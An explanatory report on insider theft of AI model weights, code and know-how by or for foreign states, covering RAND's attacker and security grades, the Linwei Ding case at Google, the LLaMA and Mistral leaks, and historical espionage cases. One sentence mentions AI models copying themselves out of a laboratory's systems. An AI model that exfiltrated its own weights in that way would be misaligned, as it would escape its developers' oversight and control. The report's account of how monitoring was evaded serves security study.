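# Insider leaks of AI model weights and code to foreign states, and what they mean for alignment work

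## What can leak from an AI laboratory, and who counts as an insider?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Each new model takes specialised chips, very large collections of data and researchers who know how to combine the two. The finished model is digital, so a copy costs almost nothing to make, and a foreign state that obtained one would save years of work and a great deal of money. The state could try to hack into the company or get a copy through someone who already has access. An insider leak happens when someone with authorised access passes a laboratory's secrets to outsiders, on purpose or by accident.

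Much of the vocabulary on this subject comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. The report is based on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

### Weights, code and know-how

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the data, and the final weights determine how the model behaves. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage. They are also the product of everything the developer spent. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

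Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into. It is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them anyway. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), so a small group could afford to use a stolen model. A state that wanted to use it in every ministry would need proportionally more chips.

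The developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy. Customers normally send their questions to the company's servers, where the company can block requests and close accounts. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief has no such limits and can also train the safety behaviour out of the copy. That behaviour comes partly from technical alignment, research on making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Later sections cover the thefts, the defences and then what a leak would do to that research.

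Insiders can reach models that no customer has seen. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues add that staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters. Someone who stole one of these versions would not need to remove those filters.

The second thing that can leak is source code, meaning the programs that prepare the data, run the training across large numbers of chips, test the result and serve it to customers. A recipient would still need chips, data and engineers good enough to adapt the programs to other machines before the code could produce a model. But the code provides a working recipe, including settings that a published paper would leave out. It also sets out the architecture, which makes it useful alongside stolen weights. Staff can often also access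 the code for safety tests and security controls, from which a hostile reader might learn where the defences are weak.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train and run. They are found in code and documents, and in the heads of the people who worked on them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the study of weights, sorts them by when they apply. Some improve training itself, such as the transformer, the network design used in today's language models. Others apply after training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer. A third group makes a finished model faster, cheaper or more accurate in use.

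How much is such know-how worth? Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind who caught up overnight could reach the same result with an eighth of the computing power. The figure covers published techniques along with secret ones, so it overstates what a thief would gain. Still, it explains the attraction for a country that has engineers and data but too few chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take the Chinese company DeepSeek as an illustration: its models rivalled leading American ones on several tests with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the computing power, at least partly through better algorithms. (The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covers only the final training run; analysts put its total spending on hardware well above $500 million.)

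The value of a stolen insight depends on who receives it. A rival that learned of human-feedback training before its publication would have gained no model to run, but it could have improved every model it trained afterwards. A criminal gang would have gained nothing unless it found a buyer. Stolen weights, by contrast, are immediately useful to nearly anyone who can rent chips, but they lose value as newer models overtake them. A state with its own AI industry has reason to want both insights and weights.

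### Hacking, distillation and open release

Insider theft is one of several ways someone else can obtain a model's abilities, and the other ways require different defences.

Unlike an insider, an outside hacker must first gain access. RAND catalogued 38 methods of attack on model weights, from exploiting flaws in outdated software to an armed break-in, and many of them start with no authorised access. However, an intruder who steals an employee's password acts through that employee's account and looks the same as the employee in monitoring software. Controls on what employees can do therefore also hold back intruders who pose as employees.

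Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which copies abilities without taking the weights. Developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can distill someone else's model by asking it a great many questions through ordinary customer accounts and training on the answers. This requires no insider, but the competitor needs a model to train and the chips to train it on, and the result is an imitation. RAND lists distillation among the attacks specific to AI. The main point its experts agreed on about these attacks was that nobody knew how feasible they were.

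Some developers publish their weights on purpose. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of these open-weight models, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Once anyone can download a model, guarding a copy of it is pointless. The harm from a leak therefore depends on how far the leaked model is ahead of the best one already free to download. However, publication doesn't prove that a model is harmless. Only one of the 37 families met all four evaluation practices that Paskov and colleagues propose for open models, and most met none.

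### Who the insiders are

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a laboratory's systems, premises or staff. The term covers employees, contractors, suppliers who hold the company's data, cleaners with a key to the server room, and outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also includes models that copy themselves out of a laboratory's systems, but here the term refers only to humans.

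Some insiders leak for money. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, gave money as his only motive, though people who knew him suspected others. A paid insider may not realise what the payment is really for, because it can look like a fee for harmless outside work.

Other insiders act under threat. RAND mentions the accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. A person who has done one small forbidden favour may also go on to do larger ones to keep the first secret.

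Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside American intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America. RAND warns that recruiters can lie about whom they represent and choose the lie to suit the target, so an employee who thinks AI progress is too fast, or the company too secretive, may believe that a leak serves that cause when it serves a foreign government. A grudge can also motivate an employee to leak, even without a recruiter.

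A state can also prepare someone before the laboratory hires them. This takes years and is expensive, but employers select on similar criteria, so the same candidate would suit many of them. Other insiders take material to start a rival business, as in the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom the United States prosecuted over AI trade secrets. A foreign state can benefit from this kind of leak even if its intelligence service never approached the insider.

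Careless insiders leak information without any motive. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to mistakes and bad habits, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried about casual conversations and conference talks. An engineer who explains a training trick to a friend at a party has still leaked it. The remedy is operational security, the everyday practices that keep sensitive information from people who should not have it. These practices cover where staff discuss their work, who can see their screens, and what they put in slides.

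These types overlap. A resentful employee may accept money, and a founder may later discover that a state is among the investors. The distinction matters because it determines which precautions might work. A background check may expose an agent placed by a state, but it can't help with an honest recruit who falls into debt three years later.

### Why legitimate access defeats the usual defences

Most security measures, such as passwords, hardware keys, guarded data centres and encryption, keep out people without authorised access. An employee with a valid account gets past them legitimately. Encryption, for instance, makes a stolen disk useless to a burglar, but a researcher who needs the data for her job works on a system that decrypts it for her.

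Insiders also know where the valuable files are and what normal activity looks like in the logs. An outsider has to discover all this, and defenders could notice the search at any step. An insider can spread a theft over weeks of normal work. The size of model weights offers some protection, since terabytes leaving a network are conspicuous, but an engineer can simply remember an architecture or a training technique.

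The experts who contributed to RAND's study disagreed on many points, including how feasible some of the more exotic attacks were, but they agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk that deserved significant effort.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND grades attacking operations by their resources, from operational capacity 1 (OC1) to OC5, and pairs each grade with a security level for protecting model weights, from SL1 to SL5.

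| Grade | The attacker | The protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 covers amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and more experienced ones who attack at random. | SL1 can probably stop amateur attempts. |
| 2 | OC2 covers professional hackers working alone, and capable groups that make only a moderate effort. | SL2 can probably stop most professional attacks of opportunity. |
| 3 | OC3 covers crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. | SL3 can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. |
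| 4 | OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of which the top states can run more than a hundred a year. | SL4 can probably stop most of these standard operations. |
| 5 | OC5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of these top-priority operations. |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The assurance of protection weakens towards the bottom of the table, and in 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The grades are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed about the highest ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

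SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the first level that is. But the OC categories rank whole operations, so the same employee can fall into different categories depending on who supports them. An angry engineer acting alone belongs in OC3. If an intelligence service supports that engineer with money, tools and technical advice, the operation has the resources of OC4 or OC5, which is more than a laboratory at SL3 has prepared for.

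## What have insiders at AI companies taken so far?

The best-documented theft by an AI insider took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a mid-level software engineer, copied about 14,000 pages of internal documents over the course of a year while he looked for a bigger role in China's AI industry. His trial in January 2026 made public his activity logs, his private messages and the testimony of Google's investigators. The other known cases rest mostly on accusations or company statements, so this section relies heavily on Ding's.

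### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, and gave him permission to read the confidential designs he needed for the job. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he started uploading this material to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. The first batch contained 129 files. The Wire China, a magazine that covered the trial, found from the court evidence that he had uploaded nearly 600 documents within three months. The government's final count was 1,255, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

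Prosecutors built their case on 105 of these documents, about 2,400 pages describing how Google builds the machines that train its models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the designs of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and of its systems built on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most other AI companies use. Other documents covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

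None of this was model weights, but the documents would interest a country that can't buy enough advanced chips and wants to know how Google designs and connects its own.

The two sides disagreed about how much the documents would help. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, found it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. The trial did not show that anyone had tried. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone, or even that he opened them after the upload. The trial established that the documents left Google's control, but not that any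 company or agency in China read them.

### A second career in China

Ding began his uploads in the same month as his first video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. In June 2022 Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800 at the time. He was in China from the end of October 2022 until late March 2023 and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. He never told Google about the company.

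In August 2022, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library, then asked whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not confidential once a person had left the job.

In 2023 Ding left Rongshu and founded a company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups, took a seven percent stake. Ding used Google's name to raise money. A document he circulated in November 2023 referred to Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". That month he presented the company in Beijing, with a slide that described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a system.

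Prosecutors linked Ding's uploads to his business plans, arguing that he copied more documents when investors wanted more technical detail. His lawyers described him as an ordinary Silicon Valley engineer who took notes and planned to start a company. Ding had similarly told FBI agents that he kept the notes only for his career, but the judge excluded that interview from the trial because the agents had not read him his rights.

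### How Google missed the theft

Google had security measures against insiders. The indictment lists badge readers, cameras, two-factor authentication, restricted folders and a system that monitored data leaving the network. Google logged file transfers to personal cloud accounts. Its security team was supposed to get a warning if an employee's badge and laptop appeared in different places, and the company automatically limited network access for staff who travelled to China.

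Ding got past the monitoring for about a year. Matt Linton, a member of the Google security team that investigated him, testified that Ding had copied the contents of documents in a way that removed contextual information, such as the authors' names and the original folder. The software relied on that information to recognise sensitive material, so a file without it looked like an employee's own notes.

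The volume of activity also made the theft hard to detect. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices. If the rate was similar throughout the period, Ding's 1,255 documents were among roughly two billion events, or about one in every 1.7 million. A security team can't read a log of that size, so it relies on rules that pick out a few suspicious events, and Ding's files did not match the rules.

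On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google's security staff noticed 66 files, some containing information about employees, and worried that he might be planning to leave and take colleagues with him.

On 8 December a senior investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed Ding by video. It was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. where Ding was. Fuller noticed that the room was dark and thought Ding was not in the office. Ding said he had no other job and no plans to leave, and that he had kept the files as evidence of his work. He then signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies of Google's non-public information, and Fuller closed the case.

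Several facts available to Google contradicted Ding's account. His laptop's network address pointed to China. That same day, his intern scanned his badge at the entrance to his building in California, as she had on 4 and 6 December. He had asked her to do it while he travelled. She testified that colleagues often did this for one another after Google began requiring staff to return to the office. Google did not notice the mismatch between the badge and the laptop, although the indictment describes a system for detecting such mismatches. The logs also showed a year of earlier uploads that the investigation had not uncovered.

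Ding still had those earlier files in his personal account. The Justice Department says he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he sent his resignation on 26 December, so he did it after signing the statement that he had deleted everything.

On the night of 28 December, someone outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing a month earlier. That person has not been publicly identified. Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour, and investigators then searched his history and found the uploads. The next morning Ding came to the office on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of files from his laptop before Google locked it. Google referred the matter to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his home the next day, one day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

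The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is too generous in crediting Google with detecting the theft. Google's monitoring caught the small batch of December 2023, but the company let the matter go after one conversation. The discovery came more than nineteen months after the first upload. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". The scale of the logs is a fair excuse for missing the first upload, but a weaker one for the December inquiry, when investigators had a name and needed to search only one employee's records.

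### Two offences, and the problem of proving a state's role

The United States charged Ding under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The Act's two main offences both require a trade secret, which is legally defined as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret.

Theft of trade secrets means taking a trade secret to benefit anyone other than its owner, including a local competitor, while intending or knowing that this will injure the owner. Economic espionage means taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, an entity it controls, or its agent. Each count of theft carries up to ten years in prison and each count of economic espionage up to fifteen, according to Reuters. The maximum fines are $250,000 for theft and $5 million for economic espionage.

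Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, one of each for every category of document. Ding's lawyers disputed that the documents were trade secrets, which both offences require. They said that many of the 105 documents were open to more than 160,000 Google employees, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information had already appeared in patents. A laboratory that labels its files carelessly and opens them to all employees therefore makes theft easier and gives a thief's lawyers an argument in court. The jury rejected that argument and found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026, after an eleven-day trial and less than three hours of deliberation.

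In June 2025 the judge, Vince Chhabria, let the espionage counts go to trial but called the claim that Ding wanted to benefit China rather than himself "dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024). On 20 August 2026 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. He had already refused a new trial that June.

Chhabria's reasoning depended on when Ding formed any intent to benefit the Chinese state, because economic espionage requires that intent at the time of the theft. Ding finished copying the files in spring 2023. The evidence connecting him with the Chinese state came from the following autumn and winter, when he met a state-owned company in Shanghai, cited national AI policy to investors and applied to a talent programme, a government scheme that pays experts to bring their knowledge to China. Prosecutors asked the court to infer that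 he had already planned these actions in 2022 and early 2023. Chhabria called this "too great a leap".

The government also pointed to December 2023, when Ding, who by then had dealings with state bodies, downloaded the files to his own computer. But the judge doubted that moving documents Ding had already stolen could count as stealing them again. At a hearing covered in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, the judge added that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft of trade secrets. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

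In acquitting Ding, Chhabria found only that the trial had not connected Ding's dealings with the Chinese state to the theft. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that none of Ding's Chinese colleagues appeared to have government ties. In his view, the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government".

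Ding's lack of organisation also helped him. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, two California lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), point out that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that a theft was for a foreign government. Someone following an intelligence service's instructions would leave a more orderly trail, though prosecutors might not find it.

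The same difficulty would arise in many other cases. An engineer can copy files for a vague future use and look for a buyer a year later. State-owned companies and local governments are common customers and investors in China, so an ordinary business plan there may include them without any spying. And if a recruiter hides that he works for a government, the employee does not meet the law's requirement of intending or knowing that a state will benefit.

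Counts of espionage convictions are a poor measure of how much foreign states receive, because even a state-owned defendant can escape conviction. On 13 July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a fifteen-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three subsidiaries, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the department can't bring the same charges again.

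### The sentence, the sanctions and the appeals

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to eleven months and 29 days in prison. The federal sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months, but the judge considered that too low for the offence, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg Law's reporting. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors couldn't show Ding meant to cause any, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

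Many insiders whom a company catches early could make that argument. Google still had its documents, and Zhisuan had not taken any of Google's customers. Any harm from stolen know-how comes years later, in another country's data centres, and a court can't easily put a dollar figure on it.

The judge also ordered two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) both give $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500. Either amount is small compared with the statutory maximum. Other consequences may matter more to Ding, whose lawyers told the court that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology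 company and might have to leave the United States.

On 19 October 2026 the State Department then sanctioned his backers: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three Chinese entities linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which targets those who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The department did not have to prove to a jury that anyone had intended to help the Chinese government.

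Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the Treasury's entry for one MiraclePlus fund. The measures block the fund's property under American jurisdiction, prohibit nearly all transactions with it and restrict loans to it from American banks. Zhisuan has little left to lose, since Ding's lawyers had already described it as defunct, but the measures could be costly for an investor that funds many start-ups. They also give other investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology comes from.

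China's commerce ministry objected the next day, saying the country's progress in AI came from its own research and had "nothing to do" with stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry promised "necessary measures" without specifying them.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions and that Ding is appealing his conviction for theft. The department faces a demanding test, but the judge also had to meet one. He could overturn the verdict only if he concluded that no rational jury could have convicted Ding of espionage on the evidence.

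### Accusations at xAI and OpenAI

Companies, as well as prosecutors, can act against an insider. Since 2016 American companies have been able to sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. They don't need to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and they can ask the court to stop a former employee from using the material.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving to join OpenAI. Shortly afterwards a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The alleged beneficiary was an American competitor, so the suit says little about foreign states. But it concerns the same weak point as the Ding case, the period when an employee has decided to leave and still has full access.

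More recently, in October 2026, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, only under a statute on recording. He is not charged with trade-secret theft or economic espionage. The charge is not a finding of guilt, and even a conviction under that statute would not establish that weights or code were leaked to a foreign government.

### Have insiders taken model weights?

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. All seven categories of documents stolen in the Ding case concern chips, networks and data-centre software rather than model weights. However, people with authorised access have released weights against a developer's wishes at least twice.

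In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later a link to the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, which let anyone download them without Meta's approval. The source was apparently someone Meta had approved. Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for general download that July.

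In the second leak, in January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model from the French AI company Mistral on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Someone had quantised the copy, rounding its numbers to make it smaller, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy.

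Meta and Mistral had already given the weights to outsiders and relied on them to respect the terms, so neither leaker had to break into a guarded system. The two leaks are therefore poor evidence of how easily an employee could take the weights of a closely guarded frontier model. They are better evidence of the risk of sharing weights, because each organisation that receives a copy, including any supplier or evaluator, has staff whom the developer did not hire and can't monitor.

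The damage was limited in both cases. Meta had meant LLaMA for wide use in research, and the Mistral model was already old.

### What can so few cases show?

Ding had no known training in espionage, and his methods were clumsy, but he still removed thousands of confidential pages from Google, which had monitoring software and a security team. Although this is only one case, it shows that a laboratory with similar controls cannot assume they would stop a more careful person.

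The cases can't show how often such thefts happen, because court records contain only the thefts that somebody noticed. Suppose three thefts have come to light. The true number would be about six if companies discover half of all thefts, and about 150 if they discover one in fifty.

The known thefts are also unlikely to be typical. Ding exposed himself by advertising his connection with Google, which he needed to do to attract investors. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the leakers posted the weights publicly. An employee who copies files for an intelligence service has no reason to do either, and the service has good reason to keep what it receives secret. The public record therefore probably understates the share of thefts committed for intelligence services.

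The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only mildly reassuring. It is plausible that nobody has taken frontier weights, because they are large and laboratories guard them more closely than design documents. But the public would learn of a successful theft by a state only if the laboratory or a government discovered and disclosed it.

Companies' own files may not show everything insiders have taken either. Google's case on Ding was closed for nearly three weeks in December 2023. Its investigators had a record of 66 files, an explanation from Ding and his signed statement that he had deleted everything. Without the tip, he would have flown to Beijing on 7 January, and the case would probably have stayed closed.

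## How do foreign states reach employees, and how likely is it that they already have?

The trial of Linwei Ding produced no evidence that an intelligence service had recruited him. But in other industries, intelligence services have recruited employees of private companies by befriending them, paying them, offering them state-funded careers or threatening their relatives. They have also placed people in companies under false names.

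### Five ways to reach an employee

A recruiter who befriends an employee may never need to ask for a secret. American prosecutors say that Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian intelligence officer, came to Washington in 2018 posing as a Brazilian graduate student. According to CNN's *US charges suspected Russian spy who allegedly used fake identity* (2023), he got to know a State Department employee, someone who worked in Congress and a professor at the Naval Academy. He allegedly passed what they told him about American policy on Ukraine to the officer who directed him. An AI researcher who didn't know they were talking to a spy might mention over dinner which experiments had failed, and save a rival months of work.

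Such relationships are hard to judge from outside.

Payments are easier to trace. Peter Williams ran an L3Harris subsidiary that develops hacking tools for governments; L3Harris is a defence contractor. In October 2025, American prosecutors accused him of stealing eight trade secrets and selling them to a Russian buyer for $1.3 million, according to online.ua's *US government contractor charged with espionage for selling classified data to Russia*. He pleaded guilty later that month.

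A state could afford to pay an AI insider a large bribe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million are just a few lines of code (TechRider, *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*). High salaries make researchers somewhat harder to bribe, but contractors and cleaners don't earn them.

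Talent programmes offer a career as well as money. China started the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to attract scientists working abroad. Joining such a programme is not in itself a crime, and many members took nothing from their employers. Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola, had access to secret formulas for drinks-can coatings that had cost nearly $120 million to develop. Prosecutors said a Chinese company agreed to help her win a Thousand Talents award in return for the formulas. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the convictions two years later. Her plans for state support overlapped with the theft, which made her intent easier to prove than that of Ding, who applied to a talent programme only after copying Google's files.

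Threats to relatives work on people money would not tempt. William Sebold, a naturalised American who had worked in aircraft factories, visited his mother in Germany in 1939. German intelligence officers pressed him to spy, and he agreed because he feared for his family. He then reported this to the American consulate and became a double agent for the FBI, and his work helped convict 33 people.

In a more recent case, agents working for China flew a man's 82-year-old father to New Jersey in 2017 to press the son to return home. They wanted the son himself, not secrets, but the same pressure could work on an engineer. Much of the world's top AI talent comes from China, so AI laboratories employ many people whose parents or siblings are within the Chinese government's reach. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors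 in a stock-market filing that state-backed actors could pressure its staff.

North Korea gets its own people hired. Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight*, an alert by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the method. The applicant uses a stolen or invented identity, often with AI-generated documents and a deepfake for video interviews. The employer mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it running so the worker can log in from abroad. By one estimate, such schemes earn North Korea $800 million a year.

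In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced searches of more than 40 suspected laptop sites in Texas. The scheme involved over 70 American companies, according to The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026). Three months earlier the FBI had discovered a North Korean remote worker at a federal agency. An FBI official called it "a little bit baffling" that the worker had got through the agency's process, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency*.

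Most of these workers seem to want the salary, but eleven governments warned in July 2026 that they also steal data. Anthropic said in a filing that people have applied for jobs there under false identities. Those applications don't show that anyone was hired. Research jobs that require office attendance are harder to get this way, and a laboratory's remote contractors and suppliers are easier targets.

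### How Saudi Arabia recruited at Twitter

The closest precedent at a technology company is the Saudi recruitment of two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015. Saudi officials wanted to know who ran anonymous accounts that criticised the royal family. The recruits were Ahmad Abouammo, an American who managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep the site running.

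Abouammo's recruitment grew out of his ordinary work. A Saudi official named Binasaker had an arrangement with him "for many things", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. US Joint Appendix* (2026). The official's associates asked Abouammo to verify accounts and to deal with one that impersonated Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. Handling such complaints was part of his job.

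In December 2014 Binasaker met Abouammo in London and gave him a luxury watch. They discussed an anonymous account that alleged royal corruption. Abouammo later tried to sell the watch for $42,000. After the meeting, he began looking up private information about several accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*.

The official then paid $100,000 into a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015 and soon received another $100,000, with an apology for the delay. He replied by asking whether the official wanted anything else from Twitter. The exchange had begun with routine favours that, on their own, would have given a manager little reason to worry.

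Prosecutors say that a go-between, Ahmed Almutairi, recruited Alzabarah and flew him to Washington in spring 2015, during a visit by a Saudi delegation. Within a week of his return, he started accessing Twitter users' data in bulk, according to the complaint quoted by Setopati. He allegedly accessed the data of more than 6,000 users in six months, from 21 May to 18 November 2015 according to Middle East Eye. Saudi police had already officially asked Twitter for the details of at least 33 of them.

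Alzabarah left the United States the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, and he resigned by email on the way. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* says he then found a job in Saudi Arabia that let him continue working for the kingdom. Neither he nor Almutairi has stood trial, so the claims about them remain allegations.

A San Francisco jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of fraud, acting as a foreign agent and other offences, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned one conviction, for sending the FBI a fake invoice, because he had been tried on that charge in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect the foreign-agent and fraud convictions, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

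The harm to Twitter's users is harder to prove. Plaintiffs and human rights groups blame the stolen data for arrests of Saudi critics, according to Claims Journal's *Spies in Silicon Valley* (2020). A Saudi court sentenced one anonymous critic to 20 years in prison, but Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023) notes that nobody has established how the government identified him.

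For an AI laboratory, the case is more useful for understanding leaks of know-how than leaks of weights, because email addresses and phone numbers, like a training technique, can fit on a screen, while model weights are far too large.

### Klaus Fuchs and A. Q. Khan

Two nuclear insiders did far more for a foreign state than the Twitter employees, and both volunteered. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and offered to help Soviet intelligence that year. From 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

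The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied that design. A common estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The British security service had cleared Fuchs for secret work, and his spying came to light only in 1949, when American codebreakers read old Soviet messages.

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium using gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines can also produce material for bombs. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister and offered to help. He had access to secret centrifuge designs because his employer had asked him to translate some of them. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers, which gave its enrichment programme a head start. His network later sold the technology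 to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The comparison with AI works best for know-how. Khan's drawings, like algorithmic insights, were only a start, because Pakistan still had to buy parts and build a plant before it could enrich any uranium. Stolen weights have no nuclear counterpart because they are ready to run.

AI secrets also lose their value much faster. Centrifuge designs from the 1970s were still worth buying decades later, whereas a frontier model can lose its lead in months. A state would therefore gain more from an insider who stayed in place than from one who took material once and left, as Khan did. A leak today also adds less because states can already draw on published research and open-weight models. So the one or two years the Soviet Union saved by spying can't serve as an estimate for AI.

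### What laboratories tell their staff to expect

OpenAI trains its employees to recognise approaches by spies. Mint describes one scenario in which a spy with a child strikes up a conversation with an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. The training also covers offers of money, eavesdropping in cafés and seduction. Trainers describe how spies tried to seduce an American diplomat in Russia by sending a blonde woman with champagne, then a redhead, then a young man.

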